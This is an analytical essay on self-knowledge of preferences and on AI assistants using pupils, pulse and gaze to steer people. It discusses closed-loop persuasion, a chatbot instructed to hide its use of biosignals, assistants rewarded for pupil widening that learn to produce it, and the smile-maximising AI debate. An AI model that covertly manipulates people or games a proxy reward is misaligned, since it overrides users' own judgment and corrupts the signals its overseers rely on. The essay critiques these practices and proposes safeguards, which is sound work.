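In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, that asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

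People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions using general theories about what ought to affect them, so their explanations are right only when those theories happen to be correct.

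The researchers acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied the effect of position for fear of looking silly.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the decision itself. Suppose the diner orders the salad partly because it is at the top of the menu, but says she feels like something light. She has left out one cause, but she is still right that she has decided on salad. The omission would matter if the assistant relied on her explanation and ordered her a light soup the next day.

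The two questions aren't completely separate. If moving the salad down the menu would change her order, she probably prefers the salad only slightly. That would be a reason to doubt how strong or settled her preference is, but it wouldn't show that she secretly wants cake.

### Getting the reasons right

People report their reasons much more accurately when the possible reasons are in front of them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine features, such as its size and the nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights estimated from their choices.

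The correlations for individual people averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on choosing homes, and 0.57 in a third on choosing films. 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded.

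People might have inferred their weights from their past choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. For homes, people's own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. This suggests that people knew something about their choices that observers couldn't learn from seeing them.

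People's accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate. Accuracy also seems to depend on the topic. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found an average correlation of only about 0.4 between how important parents said various features of a school were and the weights implied by their choices. Using the stated weights instead of the implied ones would have changed 16 per cent of the decisions.

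These results don't necessarily conflict with the stockings finding. People seem to know a fair amount about the considerations they weigh, such as size when renting a home, and much less about influences they wouldn't regard as considerations, such as whether a pair of stockings is on the right.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Another series of experiments suggests people can be wrong about what they chose, even moments afterwards. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. He then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

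People spotted only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they mentioned later. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally picked. One person, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

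Later experiments extended the effect to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick survey that reversed two of each participant's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

The effect also occurs among people who rate chatbot answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose between pairs of answers and secretly swapped four of each worker's choices before asking for reasons. The workers did not object to 91 per cent of the swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that correctly linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

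But people can notice a swap without objecting to it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer, first with colour photographs and then with faces. In the first version, 41 people objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 84 per cent. The ten people who had never objected did just as well on this test. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, while others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

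Across both versions, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't mention. That figure relies on a memory test, which can't prove that someone noticed at the time. It also comes mostly from the colour photographs. With faces, people later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, so the original effect may be partly due to the difficulty of remembering a stranger's face.

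The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widened after a swap whether or not the person objected. This is a rare case in which an involuntary signal revealed something people weren't saying, but pupil size distinguished swapped from unswapped choices only 61 to 66 per cent of the time. The signal also supported the choice the person had actually made over a false record of it, and gave no reason to think they had wanted the other picture all along.

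The same is true of choice blindness in general. It shows that people sometimes go along with a false account of what they chose, especially when they were unsure or didn't much care. It can't show that the choice was a mistake, because the swap came afterwards. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. If an assistant tells the diner "You said you preferred the cake", it therefore shouldn't take her silence as confirmation.

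### Describing a preference to an AI system

People can know what they want and still describe it badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can instruct an AI system to choose for them. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. They then chose from 13 more pairs, and the researchers checked how many of these choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from different information.

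| Information given to the AI | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The AI was more accurate when given people's choices than when given their prompts, and just two choices between suitably difficult lotteries were as useful as a prompt. But the difference in accuracy was only three percentage points, or less than half a lottery in 13. With no information about the person, the AI was right 65 per cent of the time, so prompts improved its accuracy about two-thirds as much as choices did.

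The AI-written prompts nearly closed the gap, which suggests that the problem was what people wrote, not language itself. Those prompts were more than six times as long as people's and contained the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. But in a repeat of the test with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote did no better than people's own.

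Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Many people prefer a guaranteed payment to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger payment to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of risky choice, their preference shouldn't change. Prompts did worst for people who often made such reversals, and about as well as choices for people who made none.

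Participants had to pick whether an AI acting for them would use prompts or choices to learn about them. Prompts worked better for 28 per cent of people and choices for 46 per cent. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better method, which is not reliably better than chance. So letting people decide how an assistant learns about them respects their authority, but may not make the assistant more accurate.

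Ellis and Huang also gave the AI both the prompt and the past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. People who write the same instructions may therefore get different treatment depending on which company's model they use.

The experiment compared people's words with their deliberate choices and didn't measure pulse or pupils, so it can't show whether a sensor should overrule what someone says. It also scored both methods by how well they predicted further choices of the same kind, which favours the method based on choices. That standard is reasonable for lotteries but would be a poor one for a recovering alcoholic, whose past orders might predict his next drink better than his instruction not to serve him alcohol.

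### What people say they value in an answer

People's stated priorities can also seem to have little to do with what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as being factual or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models on a scale from 1 to 100. The survey hadn't asked about length, but longer answers got higher ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with about 5.6 extra points.

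The researchers first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to score how factual an answer was. By these measures, people who said they cared more about a quality didn't reliably reward it more. When the researchers then used other participants' opinions of which models were factual, creative and so on, people did tend to reward the qualities they said they cared about.

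Part of the apparent gap therefore came from how the researchers measured the qualities. Someone who wants facts has no reason to reward a page just for being full of dates and names, which can be wrong. People also thought longer answers were more factual, so a person who says she wants facts and then rewards length may still be looking for facts but using length as a poor guide to them.

People's specific requests were more informative than their general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking "Would you like that shorter?" than by asking how much someone values clarity.

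Neither kind of statement helped much in predicting which answer a person would rate higher. A model that knew nothing about the individual ordered 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information raised that by only 0.13 percentage points. People's past ratings did no better than their statements, probably because the model had only about six conversations to learn from for most people. The chatbots also dated from 2023. As with the lotteries, the study compared two things people did on purpose, since a rating is as deliberate as a survey answer.

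### Asking the person again

People can correct their own mistaken reports. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic various faces looked, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41 per cent of the alterations. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked what they had originally said, participants gave the altered rating in only 3 per cent of cases.

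Thinking again isn't always enough. The people choosing stockings denied that position had affected their choice even when the interviewer suggested it, and they might have needed to see the pairs rearranged. An assistant can help by telling the diner that she nearly always orders whatever is at the top of the menu, then showing her the dishes in a different order. She may decide that she wants the soup, or the salad after all. Either way, she is making up her mind, in Moran's sense, with better information.

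An engineer can also correct a sensor, by improving the camera or allowing for the lighting. But if the diner's pupils widen at the cake, measuring them again won't show what the first reading meant. The widening was involuntary and didn't express a judgment that could be reconsidered, so only she can say whether she wants the cake.

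## How a system can use live bodily signals to steer the person it reads

When the diner's pupils widen at the cake, her assistant can ignore the reaction or ask her about it. It can also try different descriptions of the cake, measure her pupils after each one, and keep the description that widens them most. She still places the order herself, so the assistant hasn't overridden her stated preference. But a rule that puts her stated preference first protects her less here, because the assistant has influenced what she says.

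### A thermostat for people

Louis Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares this kind of closed loop to a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the heater switches on or off until the two match. In the version that worries Rosenberg, a person takes the place of the house and a sponsor's goal takes the place of the temperature. If a bakery paid to sell the diner a slice of cake, the loop might run like this:

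1. Her glasses measure her gaze, pupils and pulse while she reads the menu.
2. Software infers that she is interested in dessert but hesitating.
3. The assistant mentions that the cake is made with dark chocolate.
4. The glasses measure her again, and her gaze either returns to the cake or drifts to the window.
5. If it returned, the assistant says more about the chocolate. If it drifted, the assistant tries the price. The last two steps then repeat until she orders or leaves.

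Rosenberg is mainly concerned with augmented reality, which blends computer-generated objects into what the wearer sees. He imagines a man in a coffeehouse whose glasses add a simulated couple at the next table while he is looking away. The couple chat until his gaze or pupils show that he is listening, then turn to how much they love their new car. They talk about performance when he perks up at the engine, and drop the sound system when it bores him. He thinks he is overhearing strangers, but his reactions are directing the conversation.

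An advertiser who targets people by profile decides what to show the diner before she sits down, using facts such as her age and past orders. A closed loop can start with a poor guess and correct it within seconds. It can also respond to things no profile contains, such as a bad night's sleep. A company could easily combine the two methods, and Rosenberg expects platforms to remember which tactics worked on each person.

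Websites already run a slower version of this loop when they count clicks and show people more of what they click on. People can withhold that information by not clicking, but the diner can't stop her pupils from widening.

Closed loops can also serve the person inside them. In the study by Imhof and colleagues, for example, volunteers who practised shrinking their pupils could see the readings and were trying to reach the target themselves. In Rosenberg's coffeehouse, by contrast, a sponsor sets the target and hides it from the man.

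Noisy sensors offer less protection against steering than one might expect. The chatbot model that Chang and colleagues built was right 64 per cent of the time, which is far too unreliable to justify overruling anyone about lunch. But suppose an assistant wants to know which of two descriptions of the cake appeals more to the diner. If it gets a separate reading of that accuracy at each of 25 lunches, and the errors are independent, the majority of the readings will be right about 93 per cent of the time. (Averaging doesn't help if the readings share an error. If one description always comes with a darker picture, the darkness alone will widen her pupils.)

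Rosenberg thinks such loops could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed, but his chapter is a warning and reports no experiment. Experiments so far have found much smaller effects.

### Asking at the right moment

One group of experiments tried to steer people's answers by changing only when they had to answer. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), volunteers heard statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable". They then saw two answers on a screen, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable", while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

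The researchers first checked whether gaze revealed which way people were leaning. The computer interrupted 20 volunteers once they had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. The volunteers chose the answer they had looked at longer about 60 per cent of the time.

For the next 20 volunteers, the computer secretly picked one of the two answers at random as the target before each trial. It asked for their choice once they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250, or after three seconds if they hadn't. The researchers left the trials that timed out out of their main analysis. In the remaining trials, people chose the target 58.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 55.4 per cent for another 21 volunteers, who could also answer before the computer asked. Nobody reported noticing a link between their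 gaze and the timing of the request.

The attentional version of the drift-diffusion model predicts that the moment when people are asked to choose can affect what they choose, because their evidence drifts towards whatever they are looking at. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a woman who has given up veal for moral reasons but still loves it. Her eyes move between the veal and the chicken on a menu, and the waiter happens to arrive while she is looking at the veal. She orders it, though she might have chosen the chicken two seconds later. An assistant that tracks her eyes could ask for her order at such a moment every time, which a waiter could do only by luck.

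### The trials that timed out

In 2018, Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley repeated the experiment and found that the timing could bias some perceptual judgements but not moral ones. They suspected that the original result came from leaving out the trials that timed out.

A woman whose opinions can't be steered could still appear to follow the computer's secret picks. Suppose she answers 100 questions, and the pick matches her opinion on 50 of them. She looks longer at answers she agrees with, so her gaze triggers the interruption on 45 of those 50 questions but on only 25 of the other 50. If the researchers keep only those 70 trials, she appears to have followed the pick 64 per cent of the time (45 of 70), although her answers matched it on exactly half of the 100 questions.

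Pärnamets and colleagues had already found that the effect shrank but remained when they included the timed-out trials. To find out why Newell and Le Pelley found no effect, Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, repeated the experiment with 56 students. They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's volunteers had firmer opinions on the original questions, so they chose 36 moral questions on which similar students had split roughly evenly. They also included 36 other questions, mostly factual, without checking how evenly people split on them.

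| Experiment | Trials that timed out | Chose the secret pick, timed-out trials excluded | Chose the secret pick, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, 20 people | 15.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, 21 people | 9.9% | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, moral questions | 23.6% | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey, other questions | 64.9% | 65.7% | 49% |

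On the moral questions, people chose the secret pick in 62.7 per cent of the trials that didn't time out and 20.2 per cent of those that did. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the trials (76.4 and 23.6 per cent) gives about 52.7 per cent overall. Falandays and Spivey report 52.3 per cent, probably because they averaged each person's percentage instead of pooling the trials.

The results for the other questions support Newell and Le Pelley's criticism. They seem to show the largest effect when the timed-out trials are excluded, but no effect when every trial is included. So excluding those trials can make it look as if people have been steered when they haven't.

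That leaves an uncertain effect of about two percentage points on the moral questions. It was significant in the simpler of two statistical tests, but fell short of the usual threshold in the one that allowed for differences between people and between questions. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* describes a similar experiment on perceptual choices. It also dropped the timed-out trials, so its results are open to the same objection.

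Better evidence comes from an experiment that didn't need to exclude any trials. As Falandays and colleagues explain, Minou Ghaffari and Susann Fiedler showed and hid the two answers in a pattern that copied an earlier participant's gaze. People then chose the earlier participant's answer 53 per cent of the time on moral questions. The pattern had no effect on questions about making a sacrifice to help others, such as whether to carry a stranger's shopping.

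### Who can be steered this way

If the effect is real, the timing changes two to four answers in every 100. That hardly matters for one diner at one lunch, but it might matter a great deal for a delivery app that takes a million orders a day.

The effect also seems limited to nearly even choices. In a simulation by Falandays and colleagues, the timing moved choices between equally attractive options by about six percentage points, but by only two when one option was much better. This is somewhat reassuring, since someone who is almost indifferent between two lunches loses little by getting either. But a nearly even choice can still be important. The volunteers who answered questions about killing and God rated the questions' importance at 4.9 out of 7 on average. People may also be torn between two jobs or two candidates, and a campaign could use the response-time methods of Benkert and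 colleagues to find groups where many people are undecided.

A company can also steer people without reading their bodies. Falandays and colleagues altered a computer mouse so that the cursor moved less than half as far when people moved it away from a secretly chosen answer. This slightly affected what they chose, even for questions on which people weren't evenly split. Banning eye tracking would therefore not stop companies from influencing choices through the design of a device.

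### A chatbot with access to pulse and pupils

Wei and colleagues built a chatbot that comes closer to Rosenberg's loop than the gaze experiments, which didn't change what people saw according to their reactions. The chatbot could adjust its argument after each reply. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in pulse sensor and eye cameras. Each picked four topics they had a clear opinion on, such as AI in education, and talked about each for six to eight minutes with the chatbot, which took the opposite side.

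In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received data after each turn on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with their resting averages. The researchers instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone, and not mention the signals. In the other two, it got neither the data nor these instructions. Participants didn't learn that the chatbot could use their signals until halfway through the session.

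Before they were told, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole session, their opinions shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53 per cent) and 12 of 46 without them (26 per cent). They moved away from its position in six conversations of each kind. On average, people shifted 0.57 points more towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

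These are large differences for such short conversations, but with only 24 participants, most of them probably students, a few unusual people could have strongly affected the result. The researchers measured opinions straight after each conversation, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted a day. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. A current model might use the signals better, or it might argue so well without them that they add little.

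The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, because the data and the extra instructions always came together. In an earlier check, judges comparing replies saw signs of adaptation to emotion almost every time when the chatbot had both, 15 per cent of the time when it had only the instructions, and 3 per cent when it had only the data. So the instructions alone probably don't explain the change in its replies. But a chatbot told to react to a racing heart may change its tone even if it can't tell why the heart is racing.

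The chatbot's change of style may have been enough to persuade people. When it had the signals, about 68 per cent of its replies in a typical conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent when it didn't. If people find statements more persuasive than questions, any company could get the same result by telling its chatbot to ask fewer questions. A future experiment could test this by secretly giving the chatbot another person's heart rate and pupil data. If it persuaded people just as well, the gain wouldn't depend on reading the person it was talking to.

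### What happened when people were told

After the halfway announcement, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive overall, and the advantage from having the signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, too small to distinguish from chance. But Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that the signals had less effect on people's opinions. People may have become more critical of the chatbot without becoming harder to persuade.

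This is only a possibility, because the announcement always came at the midpoint and people may have been getting tired or bored. But ratings rose slightly before the announcement and dropped straight after it, rather than declining steadily through the session. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate change in how far opinions moved.

Research on other kinds of personalised persuasion suggests the effects would be modest. Wei and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponents, but they also cite large studies in which tailoring messages to individuals added little to a strong general argument. Those studies used profiles instead of live signals, so a closed loop might still do better. But they suggest that a good argument works on many people for the same reasons, so it would be surprising if the extra 1.42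 points from pulse and pupil signals held up in a larger study.

### Designing for a wider pupil

Wei and colleagues used the signals as a means of changing opinions. A designer can also make producing the signal the goal. Sterling Crispin, who spent more than three years as a neurotechnology researcher at Apple, worked on early research for the Vision Pro headset. According to AppleInsider, he described predicting clicks from people's pupils, which react beforehand, partly in anticipation of what will happen next. A designer could then monitor the eyes while "redesigning the UI in real time to create more of this anticipatory pupil response".

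The patent application *Biofeedback method of modulating digital content to invoke greater pupil radius response* (European Patent Office, 2021) has the same aim. It describes showing a viewer an object with some visual characteristic and measuring their physiological response. Patent Leaderboard's *Sterling R. Crispin* lists Crispin as one of three inventors on the American patent of that name, which Apple received in November 2024.

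A designer could have an innocent reason to want a bigger pupil response. Crispin compared the idea to a crude brain-computer interface that works through the eyes and doesn't require surgery. If someone wants to press a button, a design that makes her pupils react more clearly could help the headset detect her intention sooner. A patent also doesn't show that a company sells what it describes.

A problem arises if a system also treats the response as evidence of what she wants. Another application, Apple's *Pupil Modulation As A Cognitive Control Signal* (2020), describes a device that detects a peak in pupil size, infers that the person is interested in an object or intends to select it, and acts on that inference. The application accounts for changes in lighting and for drugs that affect the pupils, but those corrections won't help if the device's own design widened her pupils. A headset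 that combined the two ideas could produce the response and then treat it as a sign of her intention.

### When the signal becomes the goal

Suppose the diner wants cake at 10 of 100 lunches. While her assistant only observes her, her pupils widen at 6 of those 10 lunches and at 18 of the other 90. She therefore wants cake at 6 of the 24 lunches where her pupils widen, or 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all lunches, so widened pupils are weak but useful evidence.

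Now suppose the company rewards the assistant whenever her pupils widen at the cake. By trial and error, it learns to show the cake against a dark background with a sudden sound. Her pupils now widen at 9 of the 10 lunches when she wants cake and at 81 of the other 90. The chance that she wants cake when they widen is 9 out of 90, or 10 per cent, the same as before anyone looked at her pupils. The company now records a reaction to cake at 90 lunches instead of 24, but the reaction no longer provides any information about what she wants.

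A better sensor could fix this by filtering out reactions to darkness and noise. But the assistant might learn to make her actually crave cake, perhaps by releasing the smell of warm chocolate when she is hungriest. The reading would then be accurate, and the company could truthfully say that she wanted cake when she ordered it. But the company couldn't use her craving to justify what the assistant did, because the assistant caused the craving.

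Steering is a serious problem for the view that signals should sometimes override words. Supporters of that view want a system to use signals to find out what someone wants and then provide it. But a system that can also change what she wants can meet the same standard by giving her whichever desire is easiest to create and fulfil. Even as the sensor became more accurate, its readings would show each time that she got what she wanted.

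Every desire has a cause, and a desire doesn't stop being someone's own because somebody else encouraged it. A diner may like chocolate because her grandmother baked with it, and a waiter who describes the cake well can make her want it too. But she can see that the waiter is trying to sell her dessert and make allowances for it, which she can't do with a system she doesn't know is reading her pupils. The system can also adjust its approach every second in response to them, which neither the waiter nor her grandmother could do.

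A system can also steer what a person says. An assistant rewarded whenever she says "I'm happy with that" may learn to flatter her, or to ask only when she is in a good mood. Stated opinions also shifted in Wei and colleagues' study, so a person's words don't automatically show what she would have wanted without the system. Her words do have one advantage as a check, because she can take back a statement if she learns how the assistant got her to make it. Learning about the dark background won't necessarily stop it from widening her pupils.

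### Machines that work for smiles

The same difficulty arose in an early debate about advanced AI. In a 2001 article, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability into more intelligent machines and use it to reward them, so that they would learn to do whatever made people happy.

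Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a machine trained to recognise smiles in photographs might respond equally to tiny pictures of smiling faces. A powerful enough machine could then fill the galaxy with molecular smileys instead of making anyone happy. It would not have learned to tell these from real smiles, because its training examples included no such pictures.

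Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly poor recogniser, since any human can tell a person from a picture and a superintelligent machine would surely do better. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could tell them apart, understand that its designers had meant real people, and still pursue the pictures if its reward system counted those.

Engineers could rule out the pictures, as Hibbard says, but a reward that counted only the smiles of happy people would still let the machine drug them or lower their expectations until small things delighted them. Bernheim imagines a similar case, in which an authority exploits people while a machine gives them the brain activity of a delightful life. In both cases the measurement of happiness can be correct, but people would object to how the machine produced the happiness.

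The diner's assistant couldn't do anything that drastic, but if its maker rewarded it for her smiles, it might tell her jokes while she ate and attribute the smiles to the cake.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Rosenberg wants companies to tell people whenever a device monitors their emotional or physiological reactions. Wei and colleagues would go further and display a sign the whole time a chatbot has access to such data, with more detail for anyone who asks. The sign would describe where the data go, not what the system thinks the person is feeling, since that guess may be wrong. These measures would make secret steering harder, but the limited evidence so far suggests that telling people changes their opinion of the chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's effect on them.

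An off switch is a stronger safeguard if it actually removes the signals. Wei and colleagues say it should also remove the instructions for using them, and that people should be able to reach it during a conversation. But it only protects people who know they need it, and the man in the coffeehouse doesn't know that he does.

Rosenberg also proposes that virtual products should glow or shimmer so that people can't mistake them for real ones, and that virtual salespeople should say who is paying them. These measures would expose the couple at the next table, but they wouldn't help against an assistant that waits until the diner is looking at the cake before asking for her order, because nothing she sees or hears is fake. A simple defence is to let her decide when to order, or to have the assistant ask at a fixed time.

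Apple's pupil-control application contains a different safeguard. When a user's intent is unclear, the device may take only a minor step, such as highlighting an item, and the user must do something more before it opens or deletes anything. This is a good way to prevent accidents, but it assumes that the device doesn't influence the user's confirmation. A closed-loop system can use her bodily signals to keep adjusting how it influences her until she confirms.

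Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops that AI agents use to maximise their persuasive effect on someone. Unlike disclosure, a ban would address the loop itself, and it needn't prevent a stress monitor from helping someone relax at her own request. But regulators would have to distinguish persuasion from help. Apple's patent application *Eye-gaze based biofeedback* (2025), for example, covers estimating a person's attention from her gaze to enhance an experience, which could describe a study aid or an advertisement. The European Union already bans some manipulative AI, but a regulator would still have to find out what a particular system was optimising for.

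The term "real-time" also leaves a gap, because a company could record the diner's reactions at lunch, retrain its assistant overnight, and use the improved version the next day. Rosenberg separately proposes barring platforms from keeping records of people's behaviour, which would close much of this gap if the ban also covered bodily signals.

Wei and colleagues recommend that systems log which signals a chatbot received, when it received them, and what instructions it had, so that outsiders can check. Outsiders could have used such a log to discover the arrangement in their own experiment. They might learn less from the log of an assistant that had been trained through rewards to steer people, because nobody would have written an instruction to manipulate them. Auditors would also need to know what the company had rewarded, and to compare people's choices with the signals on and off. If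 the diner orders cake twice as often when the assistant has access to her pupil signals, the company should have to explain why.

A company can avoid much of the problem by never rewarding an assistant for a bodily response. It could instead ask the diner the next day, with the glasses off and the assistant not involved, whether she was glad she ordered the cake. Her answer would be slower and harder to collect than a pupil reading, and people sometimes talk themselves into being pleased with what they bought. But she would give it while the assistant wasn't adjusting itself to her reactions.

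## What happened when institutions trusted the body over the person

Governments have relied on involuntary signals, or tried to, when deciding who could hold a job or stay in a country where they were safe. The people they tested had much more at stake than the diner, who can send back the cake if an assistant misreads her pupils, and it was much harder for them to object.

### Canada's fruit machine

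In the 1960s, the Canadian government tried to keep gay people out of sensitive jobs, on the theory that foreign spies could blackmail them. Gay employees had good reason to hide their sexuality, so in 1960 the head of the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), suggested asking experts whether a test could help identify them. In *The Fruit Machine*, a secret government memo, Close (1980) pieces together what happened next.

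In 1962, Frank Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University, proposed an apparatus that would record people's pupils, palm sweat and pulse as they responded to pictures and other stimuli. He needed gay volunteers to learn what their responses looked like, and in 1963 the RCMP approached 15 men it knew to be gay. The RCMP said it couldn't supply any women because it had no contact with lesbians. It also wanted other departments to provide the heterosexual volunteers, and Close hints that its own officers had refused. The project ran out of people to test. According to the University of Ottawa's online exhibit *The Crack Down*, it ended in 1967, after it had become clear that there was no scientific way to detect who was gay.

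The method was unlikely to work, because a heterosexual clerk's pupils might widen from fear of losing his job. The reasoning behind the test was even worse than the test itself. Gay employees were open to blackmail largely because the government would dismiss them if it found out they were gay. Even a perfectly accurate fruit machine would have led to more dismissals without identifying any spies.

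Close found no evidence that the machine ever got past the experimental stage, so nobody is known to have lost a job because of its readings. A royal commission on security had nevertheless recommended continuing Wake's research as "a Canadian contribution to the development of the investigative process". The RCMP investigated people by other means, and according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, many of them lost their jobs or were demoted, even if they had no access to secrets. In 2017 the government apologised and set aside $145 million for compensation.

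### Proving to the Czech Republic that one is gay

Canada wanted to catch people who denied being gay, whereas the Czech authorities used a bodily test on asylum seekers who said they were gay, because they suspected some of lying. According to the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, Czechoslovakia developed the test in the 1950s to catch conscripts who falsely claimed to be gay to avoid military service.

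*The practice of ‘phallometric testing’ for gay asylum seekers*, from the European Union's rights agency (FRA), describes a procedure for checking whether men seeking asylum were gay. If a man's interview contained inconsistencies, officials could propose that a sexologist measure his genital response to heterosexual pornography. If he did not respond, they considered his homosexuality proven. If he refused the test, they might doubt his claim.

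Bisexual men and many gay men could fail this test while telling the truth. *Testing Sexual Orientation* (2010), a report by the refugee advocacy group ORAM, cites research by Kurt Freund, who developed the technique. In one of his studies, 25 per cent of gay men responded to heterosexual material. A straight man who was too frightened to respond to anything would have passed. Ivo Procházka, a Prague sexologist who used the technique in his practice, told GlobalPost (2010) that it was about 70 per cent accurate when people were comfortable and 40 per cent accurate when they were under stress. Random guessing between two answers would be 50 per cent accurate.

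The Czech interior ministry said it had used the test in fewer than ten cases. A Czech refugee organisation told GlobalPost about three of them, two men and a woman. Both men came from Iran and had police reports proving that courts there had convicted them of "perverse activity", but officials still asked them to take the test. All three tried to avoid it but gave in, and all three received asylum. None would take legal action because they feared losing their claims.

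The Czech sexual arousal test for asylum seekers isn't known to have sent anyone back to danger, but officials asked for it although they already had good documentary evidence. The applicants' consent also meant little. In Radio Prague's *EU criticizes degrading practice of sexual arousal testing for asylum seekers*, Magda Faltová of a Prague migration charity says applicants agreed because they feared that refusing would make their claims fail. In 2009, a German court halted the transfer of an Iranian man to the Czech Republic because he might face the test there. By May 2011, the Czech authorities said they had stopped using the test after UNHCR intervened.

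### What the EU's top court decided

In *A, B and C v Staatssecretaris van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union barred such tests across the EU. The case came from the Netherlands, where officials had disbelieved three men who said they were gay. One had offered to take a test, and another had submitted a film of himself having sex with a man.

The court held that authorities may not accept evidence of either kind, because it violates human dignity even when the applicant volunteers it. Its press release, *The Court clarifies the methods by which national authorities may assess* (2014), adds that if some applicants could offer such evidence, others would feel they had to, and it would soon be compulsory in effect. Advocate General Sharpston's advice to the court, *A, B and C* (2014), points out that a man can produce a response by imagining something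 other than the picture in front of him.

The ruling limits how officials may check an applicant's claim to be gay, but it doesn't require them to believe him without checking. The court called his declaration "merely the starting point", which may need confirmation. That seems right, because "I am gay" is a factual claim here, and the state has a legitimate reason to check it before granting asylum.

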